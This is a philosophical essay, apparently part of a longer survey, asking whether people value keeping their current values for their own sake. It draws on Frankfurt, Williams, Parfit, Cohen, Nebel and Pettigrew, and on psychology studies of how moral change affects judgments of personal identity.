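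A widower who hopes that his grief will fade usually wants to stop suffering, not to stop loving his wife. On Scheffler's account, valuing her makes him susceptible to different emotions in different circumstances, so he can go on valuing her while sorrow gives way to fondness, with some sadness on anniversaries. If he hoped to feel nothing at all, even when he came across her photograph, he would be hoping to stop valuing her, and few mourners hope for that. Some even fear getting over a death because they suspect it would mean they no longer cared, and they seem to want their love to last. Kubala observes that when a friendship ends, we feel that our sadness is appropriate, which might explain why a person would be uneasy about being cured of it too quickly.

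Suppose a woman with an over-strict conscience lies awake because she told a neighbour that she liked his new fence, and she would love to be less scrupulous. She might only want to stop feeling anxious and losing sleep, in which case she isn't wishing to care less about honesty. She might also have come to believe that honesty permits kind remarks like hers. In that case she has changed her mind about what honesty requires, but she cares about honesty as much as before.

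But she might still believe that honesty requires what she always thought it did, and want it to matter less to her. This wish to change a value needn't conflict with Frankfurt's account, since she can be committed to caring about honesty without being committed to caring as much as she does now. She might even wish that honesty didn't matter to her at all. She could still meet all of Scheffler's conditions, because she believes that honesty is good, thinks her guilt is deserved and acts accordingly. Lewis would have to say that she doesn't value honesty. Frankfurt's remark that we can accept our attitudes as our own in "weary resignation" seems to describe her better, but being resigned to a concern falls short of wanting it to continue.

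The lover and the woman with the strict conscience are therefore the test cases for the claim about values. Both count against it, unless we define caring about something to include wanting to go on caring. We can define it that way, but we would then need evidence to find out how many people care, in this demanding sense, about honesty or the welfare of others. Quinn makes a comparable point about Frankfurt's claim that parents generally care about their small children's good only for its own sake. He suspects that this is less common where people depend on their children in old age, and he says that settling the matter would take empirical evidence.

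### What the wish to go on caring is for

Even if Frankfurt is right that everyone who cares about something wants to go on caring about it, we would still not know whether anyone wants this for its own sake. The donor could have that wish as part of her caring and still lose it without regret once she had set up the trust. Parfit's young Russian likewise has a way to help the peasants even if his ideals fade, because he arranges in advance to give away land he will inherit.

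Her wish may depend entirely on her concern for people who are going blind, even if it isn't a calculated means to an end. She may never have thought about payments and simply find it unbearable to imagine being indifferent to these people. The addict's wish to be rid of his craving could also depend on what he cares about. If he wants to be free of the drug because he cares about his health and his children, we wouldn't expect him to keep wanting this if he stopped caring about both.

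Frankfurt values caring partly because it makes a person's desires coherent over time. Moran (2007), in his *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, asks whether what we care about shouldn't instead follow from our attention to the things themselves. He regards the wish for unified concerns as just one more preference, which another person could reasonably lack. For example, a woman absorbed in running a shelter is thinking about beds and winter coats. If she wants to go on caring, it is probably because of the residents, and she may have no interest in the continuity of her own desires.

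Love and friendship are harder to treat in this way, because the caring is part of what the person values. A man who values his marriage wants to love his wife in ten years' time, and no trust fund or capable successor could do that for him. Frankfurt insists that nothing can substitute for the person one loves, and the person who does the loving is just as hard to replace. The husband wants his love to last as part of a marriage he values for its own sake, which is much closer to valuing the love's continuation for its own sake than anything in the donor's case. But this explanation works only where the caring belongs to a relationship, unlike the donor's concern for the eye clinic's patients, who have probably never heard of the donor.

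In a passage of *The Reasons of Love* that Quinn quotes, Frankfurt comes closest to connecting caring about something with valuing that caring for its own sake. He writes that his children are important to him for their own sakes, and also that "loving my children is important to me for its own sake". He reasons that people need final ends, without which nothing they did would have any real point, and that love supplies them. This is a reason to have something to love, but it doesn't obviously favour keeping the loves one has over acquiring equally deep new ones. It also sounds more like an account of what loving does for us than of why we would want it apart from its effects.

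Kubala suggests that if we would feel a loss at giving up something we could fully replace, we don't value it only as a means. We could apply this test to Frankfurt by asking whether he would feel a loss if he stopped loving his children but he and they were otherwise as well off as before. Even if he would, it might be hard to say what made this a case of valuing his love for its own sake. *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* examines several attempts to distinguish valuing something for its own sake from valuing it in other ways, some by the beliefs involved and some by the emotions, and finds none satisfactory. A father's horror at the idea of no longer loving his children might be on their behalf or at losing the love itself, and he may not be able to tell which.

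## Arguments for and against keeping one's values for their own sake

A father who dreads losing his love for his children may find it hard to say why losing it would be bad if they would be fine without it. Philosophers have suggested several reasons he could give. Most of them were writing about other topics, such as survival, promises or works of art, so it isn't obvious how far their reasons apply to keeping one's values.

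### Reasons to go on living

In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Bernard Williams distinguishes desires that depend on being alive from desires that give a person a reason to be alive. A man who expects to reach eighty wants to have decent teeth by then, but he doesn't stay alive for them. He may well stay alive to see his daughter grow up or to finish a history of his town. Williams calls desires of this second kind categorical, and he calls a categorical desire a ground project if it gives someone's life meaning and motivates them to go on living. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* explains that a ground project may conflict radically with morality but need not be selfish, and may even require self-sacrifice. Williams thinks that most people have a cluster of such projects, many of them ordinary, and that a life would lose its meaning only if all or most of them were lost.

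In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Williams discusses a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir of life and has been 42 for 300 years. Everything now bores her, so she stops taking the elixir and dies. Williams argues that a longer life would give him what he wants only if he would be the one living it and if it was suitably related to his present aims in wanting to survive. If a doctor promised you another century of life but said that none of your present concerns would last the week, you might wonder whether you had any reason to want it.

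A person needs some ground projects to have a reason to want her own future, but they need not be her present ones. So this argument may not give her a reason to keep her present values whatever they achieve in the world. If the woman who runs the shelter woke up devoted to botany, she would have as much reason to want her future as before. The botanist's life may not appeal to her now, but Williams allows that someone could look forward to a future just because she wants to have new desires and satisfy them. His only condition is that she can understand how, given her character, she could come to have those desires. Most ordinary changes in people's values would probably meet that condition.

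In Williams's view, people want to survive because of their projects. If the woman would die for the shelter's residents, she cares more about their safety than about living to see it. His argument gives her no separate reason to keep caring about them once they are safe without her.

Integrity in Bernard Williams's sense means acting on the values one has, which doesn't give a reason to keep those values for their own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of his work tries to show how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects. His best-known example is George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more zealous man will take it. Williams thinks that we attack George's integrity if we tell him just to add up the consequences and accept.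 But if George stopped minding about chemical weapons, he could take the job without inner conflict. You could object that a man who drops his values when they become inconvenient has no integrity either. But that objection is about why he changed, and it wouldn't apply if he had changed his mind after years of careful thought.

### Parfit's Russian

Some people say that they would no longer be themselves if they lost their values. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an example, which *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes and criticises. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to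 consent, even if he asks her to. "I regard my ideals as essential to me", he tells her. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist, and that the man asking her is only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask. She refuses, because she thinks that only the young man could release her from her promise and that he no longer exists.

Parfit approves of her refusal. In his view, a person stays the same person over time through a chain of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions. When these connections are weak enough, it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self.

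If the Russian is right about himself, he has a reason to keep his ideals even if nobody could ever revoke the document. Losing them would be like dying, which people can dread even after they have made a will. He thinks having these ideals is part of what his survival consists in, rather than a means to it, so he comes close to valuing them, or at least his continuing to hold them, for their own sake.

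But it isn't clear that the Russian feels this way. Both of his precautions are designed to get the land to the peasants. He does nothing, such as staying away from other landowners, to keep his ideals alive. His claim that he would cease to exist also has a practical use, since it makes it easier for his wife to refuse a man she lives with and presumably loves. And by calling his later self corrupted, he implies that his present ideals are the right ones. Parfit's theory would apply in the same way to a young reactionary who fears that he will one day feel sorry for the peasants and give them his land, but a socialist who heard his story would probably hope that he changed.

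Beck mainly criticizes what Parfit says about promises. Parfit holds that nobody's promise can bind another person. Beck replies that if the middle-aged man is a new self, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance. He also doubts that only the husband has changed. Parfit admits that he remembers very little of what he experienced twenty years before he wrote the book, so after a similar interval the wife may also be a new self, no longer bound by her earlier self's promise. Beck's more relevant point here is that the Russian keeps many of his memories, character traits and other projects when he loses his socialism, and that his wife made her promise to the whole man, not just to the socialist in him. If so much of him remains, comparing the loss of his ideals to death is an exaggeration, and he has less reason to avoid losing them.

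### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. He says that besides valuing a thing for the value in it, we can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to us.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with a story about Michelangelo. He has carved his David from a uniquely rare material, and realises that he could break it up and carve an even more beautiful Eve. By Cohen's standards he should leave the David alone, because breaking it up would treat it as a mere container for beauty. Similarly, a bride may not think her wedding dress especially beautiful, but she wouldn't exchange it for a finer one that she hadn't worn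 on the day. Cohen accepts that a large enough gain can outweigh the bias and that justice always does, but thinks we should still regret what we lose.

This idea extends naturally to a person's own values. If it is good to care about honesty, then the honest woman's concern for honesty is an existing thing of value, and it is also her own. She might refuse to exchange it for an equally admirable devotion to courage, much as the bride refuses the finer dress. Cohen applied the idea to human nature. He imagined a genetic manipulation that would eliminate envy, and wrote that he wouldn't want to remove all our bad features, partly because they belong to the package that makes us the creatures we cherish. Someone who feels this way about a bad feature like envy will surely feel the same about a good one like honesty.

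Pugh and colleagues agree that people can value their own traits, even flawed ones, in this way, but point out that this gives only those people a reason to keep them. They describe a man, Charles, whose pathological envy is straining his marriage. Therapy has not helped, so he takes a drug that reduces envy. Even if he is fond of his envy as part of himself, he cares far more about his marriage, which is also an existing thing of value. The same bias can also favour intervening to prevent a natural change. For example, they suggest that a couple might take drugs to preserve a love that would otherwise fade.

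Pugh and colleagues also distinguish replacing a thing from improving it. Moving from quills to typewriters and then to computers did not threaten the identity of All Souls, Cohen's college in Oxford, but turning its chapel into a gym would. They call a change "organic" if it does not break our sense of a shared history with the thing. Slow changes are not always organic, and fast ones sometimes are. A glass tower in the middle of the main quad would spoil the college even if it took decades to build, whereas an electrician could wire the place unobtrusively in a week. By this standard, a woman has little to regret if her concern for her family gradually extends to strangers, but a lot to regret if she wakes up indifferent to both.

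Pugh and colleagues suspect that the force of such examples comes mainly from history. If Michelangelo had finished the Eve that morning and wanted to break her up to make something even better, the case for letting him would be much stronger. If they are right, someone has more reason to keep a conviction she has held for forty years than an equally good one she acquired last month. But Cohen's bias may then be unnecessary. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that people who judge actions only by the value of their results can explain many cases like Cohen's by counting historical significance as part of what makes a thing valuable for its own sake. On that view, the David would be worth more than a new Eve.

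*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) raises further problems for Cohen's principle of preserving whatever valuable things exist. Nebel imagines that All Souls starts hosting children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label, but can immediately reverse these changes. Cohen would surely want it to, but his principle favours keeping the new All Souls, provided that it still has some value. Similarly, if a drug made the honest woman care about courage instead of honesty, the principle would give her a reason to keep her concern for courage, and none to regain her concern for honesty. Nebel also observes that nobody refuses to exchange a pleasant sensation for a slightly more pleasant one, although pleasure is good for its own sake. Anyone who applies Cohen's principle to values therefore has to explain why values, like statues but unlike pleasant sensations, should be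 kept even when something slightly better could replace them.

Nebel then discusses a version that he attributes to Scheffler, on which we have reason to preserve what we value, if it is worth valuing. This version handles the drugged tea case better, because it takes time to become attached to something new. But it gives the honest woman a reason to preserve her concern for honesty only if she already values that concern, and not just honesty. Scheffler's principle can therefore support people's existing attachment to their own values, but it can't show that people without that attachment are missing something. The attachment also wouldn't have to be permanent. Nebel thinks it implausible that we should stay loyal forever to what we first valued, however much we and it have changed.

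Nebel himself proposes that we should preserve things worth caring about for their own sakes when lasting longer is good for them. This is most plausible for people, and he is inclined to include friendships, sculptures and ecosystems. But if the woman loses her concern for honesty, it is hard to believe that this is bad for the concern itself. If it is bad for anyone, it is bad for her or for the people she will deceive. By Nebel's principle we have reason to preserve her, but it seems we have reason to preserve her values only so far as this is good for her or for others.

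### Whether it is only status quo bias

A critic might say that people who want to keep their values are just biased towards the status quo. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) defines status quo bias as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the present one. Somebody who wants to keep her values, whatever they are, fits this definition, because if she had held different values she would have wanted to keep those.

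Nebel's definition leaves open whether the bias is irrational, but many economists assume it is. Nebel argues that they can't easily defend this assumption if they also think, as many do, that all our reasons come from our own preferences. Better information wouldn't always remove the bias. Calling it arbitrary doesn't help either. A preference is arbitrary in the relevant sense if nothing about its object counts in its favour, and on their view that is true of every preference.

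He nevertheless doubts that being the status quo is in itself a reason to keep something. He imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right without any cost or confusion. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because the British drive there now. Nebel thinks that a bias towards the status quo is rational only where there is some deeper reason for it, such as Cohen's, and that such a reason can sometimes meet the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed for detecting irrational attachment to the status quo. So a woman can appeal to Cohen if she thinks her values worthwhile, but if she sees them only as what she grew up with, her position is much like Parliament's. Nebel allows that we may have some reason to accept our own values as given, but warns that the disposition to do so can become excessive and irrational.

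### A pill that makes people easier to satisfy

In *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006), the philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would replace all these desires with desires only for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. If he took it, he would satisfy more of his desires over his lifetime, so he should take it if satisfying desires is all that makes a life go well.

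Most readers will probably feel they would refuse the pill. John Rawls objected to theories that treat people as ready to abandon any attachment for greater overall satisfaction, and called such people "bare persons". Nebel suggests a reason to refuse when he compares being a decent philosopher with being a great basketball player. To be a great player, he would need more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy, and he thinks his present love of philosophy can legitimately affect which life is better for him. He also distinguishes reasons for wanting to have a preference from reasons for the preference itself. A short child who dreams of becoming the world's best basketball player might be happier with another dream, but this doesn't make the other life better. Likewise, the comfort the pill offers is no reason to think well of mindless work.

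But people could refuse the pill without valuing their present values for their own sake. Arneson might refuse because he loves Sam, or because he thinks television is worth less than philosophy. Parfit suggests another explanation in *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, someone offers to inject you with a drug that will give you a strong desire every morning for another injection, and promises you a lifetime's supply. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. You would satisfy thousands more desires than you do now, but you would hardly welcome the offer. If it is no gain to acquire a desire and then satisfy it, Arneson would gain nothing from the pill to make up for what he would lose.

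We can change the pill to remove some of these reasons. Suppose it replaced philosophy with history and mountain biking with rowing, but left his marriage and friendships as they were. Suppose also that history and rowing would be as worthwhile for him and somewhat easier to do well. If he still refused, it would be more plausible that he was attached to his own concerns as such, although he might just distrust the pill. Many people would probably find this exchange much easier to contemplate than Arneson's original one, and a few might be curious to try it. If the pill also replaced his love for Sam with an equally happy love for somebody else, he would probably object again, but loving Sam is part of the marriage he values.

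### Changing on purpose

People also work hard to acquire values they don't yet have. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to value classical music for its own sake. If she already valued it fully, she wouldn't need the class, and if she only wanted a good grade, she wouldn't mind failing to enjoy the music. Callard holds that the student only partly grasps her reason for taking the class, and will understand it properly only if she succeeds. Meanwhile, the student regards her present values as incomplete and judges them by the standards of the person she is trying to become.

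If we all valued keeping our present values exactly as they are, the student would have to see her progress as partly a loss, which seems unlikely. But she is adding a love of music to what she already cares about, and she may be just as keen to keep the rest. A competitive man who tries to stop caring about winning conflicts more clearly with the idea that we all value keeping our values, because he is trying to get rid of one. Even he might feel some regret, and Callard's account doesn't rule this out.

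L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices that change the person who makes them. In her best-known example, you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and love it, but they say you can't understand what it is like until you become one. She thinks having a first child is similar. You can't know beforehand what it will be like for you, and it may change what you care about, so you can't decide by imagining how well each future would satisfy you. Paul suggests that you could instead choose based on whether you want to discover what your new life and preferences would be. Someone who wants this discovery for its own sake wants something close to the opposite of preserving their values.

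Paul's argument gives us as much reason to doubt a confident decision to refuse a new life as a confident decision to accept one. A woman who decides against children because she wants to keep her present priorities is also rejecting a life she can't fully imagine. But we don't always need to know what a new life would feel like to decide against it. Gandhi, for example, can refuse to become a murderer without knowing what it is like to enjoy killing.

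Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to make such decisions in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). One of his characters, Aneri, must choose between training as a police officer and training as a conservation officer, and expects the job she takes to influence her values. He recommends that she judge each option by a weighted average of her past, present and future values. In a simplified form, the value of option a is

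U(a) = w_past × u_past(a) + w_now × u_now(a) + w_later × u_later(a),

where the weights w add up to 1, and u_later stands for the values she would have if she took that option. Suppose that conservation scores 7 by her past values, 6 by her present ones and 6 by those she would acquire, and that the police score 4, 4 and 9. If her weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, conservation wins by 6.2 to 5.5. If she ignores her past values and gives her present ones a weight of 0.4 and her later ones 0.6, the police win by 7 to 6. Pettigrew doesn't think that rationality dictates a single set of weights.

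Even if Aneri gave all the weight to her present values, like the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe, the formula would have no separate term for whether her values stay the same. If she minds the change in itself, that can enter the formula only by lowering the score her present values give to the option that would change her.

If someone values keeping her values for its own sake, we would expect her to feel some regret about the ones she has already lost, even if she prefers those she has now. But most of us feel little loyalty to values we have given up. Parfit recalls that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did lose the desire, and it is hard to believe that he then had any reason to write poems. Pettigrew, however, gives past selves some weight, partly because we may now be benefiting from sacrifices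 they made.

### Caring about honesty and caring about what is right

People often want to keep a value because they believe it is the right one to have, but they differ in whether the value depends on that belief. One woman cares about honesty itself and hates to see people deceived. Another cares about doing whatever is right, and is honest because she thinks honesty is right. If both became convinced that honesty didn't matter, the second would have no reason left to be honest, but the first might still hate deception.

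Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), accuses people like the second woman of having a moral fetish. He thinks good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their children and friends, and not only because these things are right. He draws on Williams's example of a man who can save only one of several people in danger, including his wife. Williams says the man has "one thought too many" if he is moved by the thought that she is his wife and that morality permits him to save his wife in such situations.

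Smith argues against the theory that a belief about what is right motivates us only when combined with a separate desire to do what is right. He imagines someone who plans to vote for one party, is persuaded that it would be right to vote for another, and then wants to vote for that one instead. The theory's defenders would have to explain this change by her general desire to do what is right. Smith thinks this explanation would imply that every good person whose motives reliably follow her moral beliefs is a fetishist.

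His charge seems fair against someone who cares only about being right, but much less convincing against someone who also cares about honesty and other people. A man whose affection for his wife has cooled may look after her when she is ill because he thinks he ought to, and we would hardly call that a fetish. Caring about being right also helps when someone doubts her own values. Slave owners who cared directly about property and good order, but never about whether these were the right things to care about, had one less reason to listen to abolitionists.

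Someone with this concern should welcome correction, provided that it is likely to be correction. Let p be the probability that her present value is right. Suppose that she can go through some process, such as a course of reading and argument, which has a probability k of correcting the value if it is wrong and a probability c of corrupting it if it is right. Her chance of ending up with the right value is then

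p(1 − c) + (1 − p)k,

which is higher than p whenever (1 − p)k is greater than pc. If she is 80 per cent sure of her value, and the reading would correct a mistake nine times in ten and corrupt a sound value one time in twenty, her chance of being right rises from 0.8 to 0.94. If she joined a sect whose methods would correct half of all mistakes but corrupt 30 per cent of sound values, it would fall to 0.66. She therefore has reason to refuse the sect and accept the reading. (The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the reading might turn her into a murderer, she could reasonably refuse it at better odds than these.) She isn't trying to preserve her value for its own sake in either case.

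The woman who cares only about honesty itself, by contrast, has an instrumental reason to avoid the reading if she expects it to persuade her that deception is harmless, even if the arguments are good. Most people probably care in both ways, so they may want to hear a good argument against one of their values and also fear it.

This bears on the dispute between moral realists, who believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, and anti-realists, who deny it. If realists are correct, a person's most important values can be mistaken, and if she cares about being right, she should want to find out whether they are. The fact that she already holds a value is then no evidence for it, except perhaps to the extent that she has tested it. A realist can still value keeping her values for its own sake, but she has to admit that this may sometimes mean staying wrong.

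Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this kind, but that doesn't give them a reason to keep their current values. In their view, no independent fact could make new values better or worse than the old ones. An anti-realist who judges new values worse by her present standards has only the usual instrumental reason to resist them.

Many anti-realists also accept that a person's values can be mistaken. They may regard a value as mistaken if the person would give it up after learning all the facts and thinking everything through, which is close to the test Lewis used to define values. Such an anti-realist has her own reason to welcome correction. But she may hesitate if the person she would become after all that reflection seems like a stranger, or if reading the same things in a different order would lead her to different values. She could hesitate because she doubts the process or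 because she is attached to her current values. Her anti-realism is compatible with either, and we can't infer how common the attachment is from realism or anti-realism about moral facts.

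## Whether people think a change of values makes someone a different person

Parfit's young Russian told his wife that if he lost his ideals, he would cease to exist. If most people think of themselves this way, they share his reason for keeping their values. Psychologists have found that moral changes are usually the ones most likely to lead people to say that someone is no longer the same person.

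Much of this research begins with the case of Phineas Gage. As Shoemaker and Tobia recount in *Personal Identity*, Gage was directing a gang blasting rock in Vermont in 1848 when an iron rod shot through his skull. He survived, but went from being responsible and mild-mannered to being impulsive and foul-tempered. People who knew him said that he was "no longer Gage".

### Losing one's conscience and losing one's memory

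Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, gave 148 Americans a story about Jim, an accountant who needs part of his brain replaced after a car crash. Each participant read one of five endings, in which Jim either thinks and acts as before, can no longer recognise objects, has lost all his memories, no longer wants anything, or has lost his moral conscience, so that he can't tell right from wrong and isn't moved by anyone's suffering. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects, and 3.7 for the loss of memory and for the loss of desire. Only the loss of conscience had an average above the neutral midpoint of 4, and it was only slightly above, at 4.8.

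In the ending where Jim no longer wants anything, he has presumably lost all his fundamental values. Yet participants were more willing to call this man Jim than to call the man without a conscience Jim. They may have assumed that he was still decent, since the story said that he otherwise thought and acted as before. But they seem to have responded more to the loss of morality than to the loss of whatever Jim had cared about.

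In a second experiment, 209 Americans imagined pills that each permanently remove one trait, and rated how much a person would change, from 0 per cent ("the same person as before") to 100 per cent ("completely different now"). The average rating was 61 for moral traits, 52 for other personality traits, 40 for desires and preferences, 39 for memories and 38 for perception. Participants thought that losing the ability to recognise loved ones would change someone more (69) than losing the ability to recognise celebrities (19), although the deficit is of the same kind. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that other faculties matter to identity largely because they are connected with our social and moral lives.

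Participants rated losing one's politeness as a bigger change to identity (56) than ceasing to want to be a doctor (36). But for some people, medicine is what Williams called a ground project, one that gives their life meaning, and hardly anyone cares that much about being polite. So the traits that participants thought most important to identity aren't always the things a person cares about most.

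Two other experiments used supernatural stories. In one, 118 people had to choose which of two traits would survive reincarnation. They chose honesty in 89 per cent of the pairs that included it, and intelligence in 38 per cent. They chose every moral trait more often than any non-moral one, whether or not they believed in reincarnation. In the last experiment, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years. On average, they thought moral changes would alter the friend's true self (who he really is, deep down) by 62 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for other changes in personality and 36 per cent for changes in memory. They also thought rarer changes had less to do with identity, so moral change doesn't stand out merely because it is unusual.

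### Relatives of people with dementia

People may react differently to real changes than to stories about brain transplants. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, therefore surveyed 248 relatives and other carers of patients, recruited through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and moral behaviour, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Respondents rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as loyalty and compassion, and 15 others, such as creativity and humour. They also rated the patient's symptoms and answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

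Moral change was by far the best predictor of the answers about identity. With the other factors held constant, people who reported one standard deviation more moral change reported 0.73 standard deviations more change in identity. The figure was 0.15 for problems with language and close to zero for memory loss and for changes in the non-moral traits. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia reported 1.54 standard deviations more change in identity than relatives of patients with ALS. Even so, their average rating of how far the patient was "still the same person underneath" was 3.0, the middle of a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

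The same relative supplied both sets of ratings, so a woman who felt that her husband had become a stranger might for that reason have rated him as less loyal. The finding about memory is also less secure for Alzheimer's patients taken alone. The coefficient for memory loss was then 0.28, which is not statistically significant in a group of 114 but is too large to treat as nothing. (For moral change it was a little over 0.5.)

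Strohminger and Nichols also found that perceived change in identity accounted statistically for the link between moral change and a worse relationship with the patient. They infer that relationships suffer because the patient seems to have become someone else. A worse relationship could also partly cause the patient to seem like someone else. That explanation fitted less well in their analysis, but a survey taken at one time can't settle the order. About three quarters of the respondents were describing a spouse or partner. A wife whose husband no longer cares how she feels has lost something whatever she thinks about identity, and her answers aren't evidence of whether he would have minded the change.

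### Judgments about oneself

Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, asked about moral beliefs, which are closer to values than traits are. 103 American adults imagined a pill that changed one thing about them, such as a widely shared moral belief (whether murder is wrong), a controversial moral belief (whether abortion is wrong), a memory (their saddest) or a preference (their favourite colour). They rated how much this would change them on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings were 41 for a widely shared moral belief, 35 for a controversial one, 36 for a memory and 28 for a preference. Their answers about a stranger called Chris were almost the same. The difference between widely shared moral beliefs and memories was too small to be statistically reliable, though it was larger in a second experiment with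 266 people.

In all three experiments, participants thought that changing a widely shared moral belief, such as that murder is wrong, would change who they were more than changing a controversial one, such as a belief about abortion. In the third, with 115 people, the average ratings were 50 for widely shared beliefs and 32 for controversial ones. If people were attached to their own values as such, we might expect controversial beliefs to matter at least as much, since they do more to distinguish a person from her neighbours. How much participants thought each change would affect their relationships with others in their community statistically explained much of the gap, but how important the beliefs were to them did not. Someone who came to think murder acceptable would soon lose most of her friends, and wanting to keep them is an instrumental reason for keeping a belief.

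Importance to Chris did matter in the second experiment. Heiphetz and colleagues told some participants that the pill had changed only things Chris cared about very deeply, and others that it had changed only things he didn't. The first group thought Chris had changed moderately more, by 50 against 40. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a change in fundamental values, whatever those values are.

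In the first experiment, it made no difference whether people imagined choosing the pill or being forced to take it, so dislike of interference doesn't explain the ratings. About half of the participants also answered a question about whether two people who disagree on a moral question could both be right. Their answers had no consistent relation to how much they thought a change of moral belief would change a person, so belief in moral realism doesn't seem to explain the ratings either.

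Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, asked participants only about changes in themselves. In their first experiment, 292 people imagined changes in 40 characteristics and rated whether they would still be themselves after each one, from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"). When the question didn't say whether the change was for better or worse, changes in moral characteristics averaged 63, personality 48, preferences 37, experiences 31 and memories 26.

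The studies asked slightly different questions, but all used a scale on which 100 meant the greatest change:

| Study | Person judged | Moral change | Memory | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strohminger and Nichols, pills | Someone else | 61 | 39 | 40 |
| Strohminger and Nichols, old friend | Someone else | 62 | 36 | 31 |
| Heiphetz and colleagues, first experiment (widely shared beliefs) | Chris | 43 | 36 | 27 |
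| Heiphetz and colleagues, first experiment (widely shared beliefs) | Oneself | 41 | 36 | 28 |
| Molouki and Bartels, unspecified change | Oneself | 63 | 26 | 37 |

Strohminger and Nichols suspected that memory might matter more when people think about themselves than about others, since somebody who woke up with no memories would feel lost, while his friends would not. These figures give little support to that idea, although the questions were about particular memories and not total amnesia.

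### Change for the better and change for the worse

Phineas Gage's character got worse after his accident. *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015) tested whether people would judge his identity differently if he had improved by just as much. In the study, 140 people read one of two stories. In one, Phineas is extremely kind and enjoys helping people before the accident, and is extremely cruel and enjoys harming them afterwards. The other story reverses this. In both, a character called Art thinks Phineas is the same person but has changed, while another called Bart thinks Phineas no longer exists and the man after the accident is somebody else. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart), the average was 3.3 when Phineas got worse and 2.6 when he got better, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations.

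Tobia repeated the experiment with Parfit's Russian and another 140 people. Half read the original story. The other half read about a young man with anti-socialist ideals who makes his wife promise not to let him give the land away, but who later wants to give it to the peasants. The averages were 3.6 for the original story and 2.9 for the reversed one, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, though this figure is approximate because the published statistics are slightly inconsistent. The question also asked whether the wife was still bound by her promise, so some participants may have wanted the peasants to get the land and chosen whichever answer allowed it.

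One explanation is that people believe everyone has a true self that is morally good. According to Heiphetz and colleagues, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that adults believed this about other people. A cruel man who becomes kind then seems to be revealing who he was all along, while a kind man who becomes cruel seems to be losing himself. A review by Strohminger and colleagues (2017) reports that people across cultures see both their own and others' true selves as moral and good. This is somewhat reassuring because most participants in the experiments on identity were American. Cultures may still differ in what makes people feel continuous with their past. *Being oneself through time* (2024), a survey of 7,287 adults in 33 nations, distinguishes the perception that one has stayed the same from the sense that one's life forms a story, which can include a major change in values.

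Molouki and Bartels found that the direction of a change also matters when people judge changes in themselves. Across all 40 characteristics, getting worse averaged 50 on their scale of how disruptive a change would be, and improving averaged 27. The gap was widest for morality and personality. But what people expected also made a large difference. In a second experiment with 299 people, a trait that got worse averaged 72 if the person had expected it to stay the same, and 39 if they had expected it to get worse. A trait that improved when the person had expected it to get worse averaged 43, so an unexpected improvement was about as disruptive as an expected decline.

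The third experiment compared changes in traits with the changes that 310 people wanted. People thought they would be less themselves if a trait they wanted to improve stayed the same (an average rating of 33) than if it improved (15). This is hard to explain if people identify with who they are now and want to stay that way. Molouki and Bartels conclude that people define themselves partly by who they expect and want to become. In a fourth experiment, they checked whether participants were simply describing their ideal selves. People who were asked directly about their ideal selves gave clearly different answers.

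If only changes for the worse threatened identity, a cruel man could become kind and still be the same person, and the fact that his cruel values were his own would give him no reason to keep them. People who thought this way would be attached to having good values, but the assumption that we want to keep our values for their own sake seems to require that people be attached to their own values, whether good or bad.

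This evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Tobia's participants judged Phineas by their own values, and nobody asked a man who enjoyed harming people whether he would still be himself if he stopped. When people judge changes in themselves, they decide what counts as getting worse. A woman devoted to honesty will probably see almost any move away from it as a change for the worse, whether she cares about honesty itself or wants to keep her values merely because they are hers. The two motives would lead to different answers only if she was offered new values that she considered just as good or better. Questions about improvement don't usually involve such an offer, because a woman whose honesty improves still cares about honesty and is better at living up to it.

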